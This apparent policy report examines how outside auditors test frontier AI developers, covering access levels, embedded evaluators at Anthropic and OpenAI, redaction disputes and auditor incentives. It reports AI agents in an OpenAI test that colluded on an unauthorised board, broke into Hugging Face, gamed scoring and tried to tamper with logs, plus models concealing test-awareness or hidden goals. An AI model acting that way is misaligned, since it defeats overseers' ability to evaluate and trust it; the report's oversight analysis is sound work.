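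An auditor can calculate the impact ratio from thousands of real hiring decisions. Frontier AI has no equivalent measure because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Criteria for frontier models will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulated attacks, and will be harder to agree on.

Enforcement would be easier with perhaps ten audit reports a year, because officials could read them all. But DCWP had only 32 companies to review and still found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17. Officials also need the expertise to recognise a bad audit and the willingness to look for violations before anyone complains. Relying on complaints would work even less well for AI safety rules than it did for hiring tools, because a rejected applicant may suspect that something went wrong, but the public cannot tell when a developer has skipped a test.

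Publishing the audits helped in both New York City and the EU, because outside researchers found many of the weaknesses by reading them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies file audits in a standard format with the enforcing agency, and that the agency keep all of them, including old ones, in one public place. With only a handful of frontier developers, this would be cheap. Illinois could start by posting the redacted reports its law already requires developers to send to the state.

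## What outside testers need to see, and what developers let them see

Some of New York City's auditors scored made-up applicants because they had no better data. Outside testers of frontier models face a similar difficulty because the developer has nearly all the evidence, including the unreleased model, the version without safeguards, the results of earlier tests and the people who ran them.

### Six levels of access

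Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model built by Larkfield, the invented developer, could help someone attack a hospital's computer network. Each level of access in this table lets her answer a question she could not answer with the level listed above it.

| What the tester gets | A question she can now answer |
|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Does the model help when someone asks for a plan of attack? |
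| Raw outputs, such as the model's written reasoning and the probability it gave each word | Did the model fail because the attack was too hard, or because it suspected a test and held back? |
| Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples she chooses | Could a thief or customer train the refusals away, and what could the model do then? |
| The weights and the internal activity they produce | Does the model's internal activity differ when it lies? |
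| Internal documents and logs | Did Larkfield run other tests and leave the worst results out of its report? |
| Conversations with staff | What worries the safety team that nobody has written down? |

Queries alone are black-box access, and the weights are white-box access. The levels between them are often called grey-box.

Testers do not always get the levels of access in order. An Illinois auditor may read every relevant document without querying the model, and an evaluator with the weights may know nothing about how the company decides to release a model.

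A higher level of access doesn't guarantee an answer either. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised whom they were talking to. Newer models no longer do so visibly, so their reasoning is less useful for spotting a model that behaves differently when tested.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, presumably because someone has to tell them which documents matter.

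### The case against black-box testing

In 2024, outside testers could mostly only query models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published that year by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, bases part of its argument on attacks on safeguards. A tester with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the answer and use this to work towards a prompt that breaks the safeguards, while a tester without the weights has to rely on trial and error. If both fail, the failure of the tester with the weights is better evidence that the safeguards are strong.

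The 2024 paper "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that fine-tuning can bring out dangerous knowledge that a model has learned to hide, and that studying a model's internal activity can help explain why it fails. It also calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results.

An experiment the following year supported them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team limited to queries did not, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the weights and how much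 from the data.

By January 2026, the discussion had moved from the model to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
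- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels are useful because two audits can reach the same favourable verdict on very different evidence. At AAL-1, a finding of no serious problem depends partly on what the company showed the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about Larkfield's model, for example, might lapse when the company retrains the model or removes a filter.

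### An exchange rate for access

Developers resist giving auditors access, while more queries and computing power mostly cost money. If auditors could make up for poor access with more queries or computing power, the two sides would have something to negotiate over. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested whether this substitution works by simulating audits in which they already knew the right answer.

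For each audit, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to work out the answer from whatever the auditor could see. They varied the access ℓ, from the model's final output inwards through its layers; the number of queries n; and the size of the probe p, which was their measure of compute. This differs from the computing power that a model gets to attempt a hacking test. They recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), for every combination. If two combinations had the same score, an auditor could accept either.

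The first audit resembled a New York City bias audit. The probe had to estimate how much a simple yes-or-no classifier's average prediction differed between two groups, and the researchers built 1,650 such classifiers to practise on. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Basic statistics explains most of this. Suppose a hiring tool selects about half the applicants in each group. An auditor who sees 100 decisions per group should expect a typical error in the gap of

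√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. With 10,000 decisions per group, the error falls to 0.7 points. Seeing inside the tool is little help to an auditor who has too few applicants.

Access mattered far more in the second audit, in which a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. The probe's performance is the chance that it rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first layer added another 0.05. Someone who tests a model through the developer's own interface may therefore not be able to tell from the replies alone that the developer has replaced some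 of them.

For the third audit, the probe had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not make up for the missing layer. Further layers added almost nothing, so a developer could have granted quite limited access without weakening the audit much. But the results varied by model. The probe scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another using the text alone, and for the second model, extra data could replace the missing layers.

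These lies were easy to study because a system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's question, had told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. More access sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor of a frontier model would not know in advance which kind to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well such a detector could do in a real audit.

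Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Their experiments are too small to determine those amounts for a frontier model, and two of the three used tiny classifiers with five inputs. But they do show that a right to access can be of little use if the auditor gets only one afternoon and a hundred queries.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for the evaluator METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

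The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it and tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the report under the same title. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported more than 70,000 messages on the board.

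Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, and a tester with an ordinary account could have asked the model whether it would do that. Neither could have found out how the agents had organised themselves or what they were trying to achieve, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

The terms were still restrictive. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

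A month earlier, METR had said that a thorough investigation would first establish what the agents did and whether they deceived people or colluded. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that METR thought this could take weeks or months. Six days was enough for much of the first part, but hardly enough to trace the behaviour to training runs or judge the remedies.

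No law required even this much. SB 53 does not let officials send in an investigator, and Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not trigger the law's duty to report, because the law defines "incident" narrowly.

### METR moves into Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices and give them access comparable to what their own risk teams have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access".

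Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture.

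METR had already done outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For one in 2026, it saw five passages left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what such access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it would have left readers too confident that the true figure was below two, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

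Working inside Anthropic gave METR more evidence. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

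The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

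That right is valuable because readers know where the gaps are, though they still can't fill them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion from other researchers would help most.

OpenAI's redactions in August mattered much less, though METR had also seen much less at OpenAI. Deeper access exposes a tester to more trade secrets, so the tester's conclusion can be better founded but harder for outsiders to check.

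### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a defined subject.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI, is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.

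Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. The comparison seems fair because Goodfire will be advising OpenAI rather than checking it on the public's behalf, though its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

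Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from training. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the cost of compute, equipment and workspace but pays Transluce nothing else.

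Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because the public will learn nothing from the pilot about these models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside the management will see them, but no government body is listed as a recipient.

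Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that her team stopped a test early when the results looked bad, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the test logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

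The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as fact. But OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with an embarrassing story is unlikely to tell it under those conditions. SB 53's protections would not help much, because they cover reports to managers and public authorities but do not mention outside assessors.

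Critics told NPR that all this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation and was later one of three safety employees the company fired. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

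Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI but still considers Altman's pledge unmet, and he seems right on both points.

### The fight over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* appeared on 13 October 2026, two days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and a month before OpenAI named its assessors. By then, both companies had claimed some control over what outside assessors could publish.

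Amodei's proposal reserved Anthropic's right to redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but ruled out redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Apollo reports that its agreement with OpenAI has the same limit. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

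The ban on redacting bad news is hard to enforce because a fact can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing. For example, a rival would like to know how fast a company is automating its own research, and so would a legislator deciding whether to slow the company down.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly give companies such a delay, and it makes sense when a finding would help an attacker. In 2026, evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. Publishing the details before the companies could fix them would have been reckless.

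A finding that a company has understated a risk does not need this delay, because it does not help attackers. An agreement could therefore give the company a fixed period to fix specific flaws before assessors publish them, and let assessors publish everything else when it is ready.

Anthropic's concern about helping other developers deserves some weight too. If its methods would speed up AI research elsewhere, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was measuring. This is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep it secret. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow officials to request the evidence behind an assessor's findings, while the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI provide nothing similar.

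### Could testers leak the model?

Developers also object that each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets will leak. Theft of the model's weights would be the worst case, because the thief could remove the safeguards and the developer could never get the copy back. Even allowing queries carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary access to work out features of a hidden model, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation.

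Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. A small organisation that held the secrets of four rival developers would be a much more valuable target.

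A tester rarely needs her own copy of the weights. The developer can keep the model on its servers and let her run white-box tests there, which show her the model's internal activity without letting her copy the model. Casper and colleagues proposed secure arrangements of this kind in 2024, along with on-site work and legal duties of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on company premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

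They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This would need care, particularly if the developer's own model writes the summary, because an auditor who can't read the original can't tell what has been left out.

On-site work has its own drawback, because the developer supplies the computers and could watch what the testers do. Contracts with embedded assessors could restrict such monitoring, as the EU's code of practice does.

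Another concern, raised by Chiodo, is that auditors who work in the company's offices will go to staff drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors and having colleagues who never visit the company review their conclusions would reduce the problem but not remove it. However, auditors who tested from a distance would lose access to the documents and conversations that made METR's work informative.

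### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who study AI models will never work inside a developer such as Anthropic. They can buy an account, but companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for work meant to improve safety.

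They asked companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would not suspend those researchers' accounts. With both protections, a student who found that Larkfield's model gave dangerous advice when asked in Welsh could report the flaw, keep testing and later publish her results.

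Companies could object that an attacker might claim to be a researcher. The usual answer is to judge conduct instead of credentials, by asking whether the person reported the flaw promptly, avoided other people's data and kept any working attack private until the company could respond. A company-run programme for approved researchers is a weaker solution, because the company could leave out its critics.

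A company's promise also binds only that company. A prosecutor or an injured third party could still take a researcher to court, so Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to act as well. They propose protecting researchers who follow established good practice, without creating a "liability gap" in which a careless researcher causes harm and nobody has to pay. SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer outside evaluators no such protection.

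A safe harbour would make the first level in the table safer to use, but it would not give anyone more access. Open-weight models do allow more access, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it and inspect its internal activity, as Goyal and colleagues did. Even then, testers do not get access to the developer's documents or staff.

### What the laws guarantee

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts give some testers better access than most laws would, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them. Only a law can guarantee access for a tester the developer would rather keep out. The European AI Office has the strongest powers now in force.

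| Law, code or bill | Who gets access | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | No outside tester | Nothing guaranteed |
| Illinois audit law | Compliance auditor | All "materials reasonably necessary", unredacted; the law does not say whether this includes the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance auditor | Documents, staff and systems |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed IVO | Unredacted files, staff and models in internal use |
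| Hawley-Blumenthal (bill) | US Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notified body, where one is required | Documentation, training and test data; the trained model only as a last resort |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | External evaluators | "Adequate" access to the model, plus information, time and computing power |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or experts it appoints | Up to everything the provider's employees can see, including weights and source code |
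| China's filing rules | Internet regulator | The provider's file and the service itself, which officials test |

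## Who chooses and pays the tester

An auditor needs access to find problems and must also be willing to report them. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill forbid a developer from tying its compliance auditor's pay to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, so even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, pays an audit firm a flat fee that leaves the firm $500,000 in profit each year. The firm hopes to keep the work for five more years, and it thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. On average, a harsh report would then cost the firm

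0.5 × 5 × $500,000 = $1.25 million.

A testing firm could also lose money if someone discovered that its report was lenient. If discovery would cost the firm $10 million in future business and the firm puts the chance of discovery at 2 per cent, the expected cost is only $200,000, and a firm that cared only about money would be lenient. If regular rechecks raised the chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be $2 million, and the same firm would report honestly.

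Few auditors would deliberately favour a client to keep its business, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the bias can be unconscious. Auditors can also feel pressure without any threat from the client, because they see what happens to their competitors, as when X replaced the firm that had criticised it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. The researchers worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit, and those in the study hired private firms to do it. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney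 gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

The old system had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

The reports were still unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and usually gave them only a formal review.

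The researchers studied all 473 factories that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half at random, 233 factories, to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
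2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat checks earned more.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

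Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged Δ separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results to score each auditor. A perfect match scored zero, and reporting too little pollution gave a negative score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Auditors could therefore report severe pollution and still earn the top rate if their readings were accurate.

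### What the new rules achieved

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to recheck some factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for suspended particles, such as soot. The repeat checks found that 59 per cent of the factories exceeded the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Many auditors had apparently picked a number that would pass without attracting attention.

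Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported violations more often under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

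The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, reports this as a 28 per cent fall in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because factories cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers could similarly have little effect if bad results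 have no consequences.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat checks. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the factory.

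The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, Gujarat's regulator approved similar rules for the state's audit scheme in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor an official can choose one. J-PAL reports that factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

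### Enron and the credit-rating agencies

The United States reformed financial auditing less radically after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

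Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

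In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed to require issuers to pay upfront, presumably so that issuers could not withhold the fee for a rating they disliked. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, limited the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. But issuers could still choose and pay their agency. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

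Illinois has copied only part of the Enron reforms. It limits auditors' financial ties to developers but has no body to inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Can anyone recheck an AI audit?

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two people could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. Some parts of an AI audit are just as easy to check. If an auditor reports that Larkfield ran all ten of the simulated attacks its framework requires, a second auditor can count them in the logs.

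Rerunning the attacks is less conclusive. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 60 per cent chance of success in each attack, and two honest testers each run ten. About a quarter of the time, their results will differ by three or more successes by chance, such as five and eight. With 100 attacks each, a gap of 30 percentage points would be extremely unlikely, so a large gap would be a reason to investigate. However, a more skilled tester might get better results even under the same conditions.

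Nobody can measure whether Larkfield's safeguards are good enough, so an accuracy bonus would only reward assessors for guessing what the next assessor would think. Reviewers can still check whether an assessor looked at the important evidence, used sound methods and drew conclusions that follow from them.

Lenient auditors may also be harder to detect in AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study, and the researchers could compare thousands of readings, so a lenient auditor left a statistical pattern. An AI auditor might produce only one report a year on one company, which is too little to reveal a pattern.

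AI auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, where the auditor has to learn a client's books. They add that auditors in a market with few firms may guard their reputations more carefully, though American experience suggests concern for reputation is not enough without a regulator.

The experiment is therefore most relevant to compliance audits like the one in Illinois. It also supports having someone other than the developer choose the assessor for adequacy assessments, but repeat checks would catch much less there than in compliance audits.

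### Conflicts among AI evaluators

Specialist testing organisations are small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. They estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had probably only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI safety. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could therefore exclude many of the people who know how to do the testing.

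**Dependence on one client.** Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An evaluator with five equally large frontier clients would get 20 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator could also reduce its dependence by doing other work, such as testing less advanced systems.

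Many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They want more detailed rules for harder cases, such as an index fund that includes an AI company.

**Changing jobs.** An auditor may soon want a job at the company she is auditing, or may be checking work she did there last year. People also move between companies and government, as two people who wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53 did. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between auditor and client. Where a long period would leave too few experts, they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. California's AB 1405 requires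 a cooling-off period only for people who move from the client to the auditor, and Illinois has none.

**Access.** An evaluator that charges nothing may still depend on the developer's permission to test its next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's auditor laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). The remark is second-hand, but Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, describe the same pressure.

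Most evaluators get their money from a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. Some, such as METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI, take no fee but use the developer's models or computing power for free. This is a practical way to run expensive tests, and it does not show that either evaluator softened its findings. But an evaluator that could not otherwise afford the tests would risk losing this free access if it offended the developer. Donations avoid that problem, though a donor may have investments in AI or strong opinions about it.

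Evaluators have begun to write common rules. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bans payment that depends on the result. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but does not make the evaluator less dependent. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reported.

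### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it leaves unsolved | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | The auditor still wants the developer to rehire it | Illinois; FRONTIER Act (bill), for compliance auditors |
| Ban on pay that depends on the result | The same problem | Illinois; California's SB 813; EU platform audits; FRONTIER Act (bill), for compliance auditors; New York's A. 11636 (bill) |
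| Licensing or accreditation | The developer can pick the most lenient licensed firm | EU notified bodies; California's SB 813, which is voluntary; FRONTIER Act (bill), for IVOs; New York's A. 11636 (bill), from 2029 |
| Public registry | Registering does not prove competence | California's AB 1405, from 2029 |
| Compulsory rotation | The company chooses the next auditor | EU platform audits, after ten years |
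| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator may choose badly or give in to political pressure | EU AI Act, for some high-risk systems and for experts appointed under Article 92 |
| Pool funded by a levy | Someone still has to choose the testers | None of these laws; New York's levy pays for a state office |

The most common remedies still let the developer hire the tester. Gujarat combined certification with rotation and still got false reports, so adding both to the Illinois law would probably not be enough. Rotation can also help a company by forcing out a critical auditor.

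The EU comes closest to Gujarat's present system when the Commission assigns a notified body and the provider pays it. Under the code of practice, developers still appoint the outside evaluators.

Federal rules under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require IVOs to report their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The person in charge of each assessment would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest.

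The under secretary's power to order an extra assessment resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, because the bill lets "a licensed IVO" do the work, which could be one the developer didn't hire. This power would deter lenient assessors more if the under secretary had to recheck a random share of assessments.

A levy on developers' revenue could pay for such checks. If five developers each earned $10 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $50 million, five times the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre. The developers would still provide the money, but none could stop paying a tester because of a bad report.

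Insurers could also hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues find this attractive because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so one that covered Larkfield for up to $500 million would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. They called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but neither Illinois nor California has stopped developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

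### Objections to assigned auditors

Developers have reasonable grounds for wanting a say in choosing the tester. The first is security, since companies normally pick the assessors they trust with sensitive access, as Microsoft argued over the EU code. A regulator could address much of this concern by checking auditors' security before adding them to the list, though developers would still have to trust the regulator's judgement.

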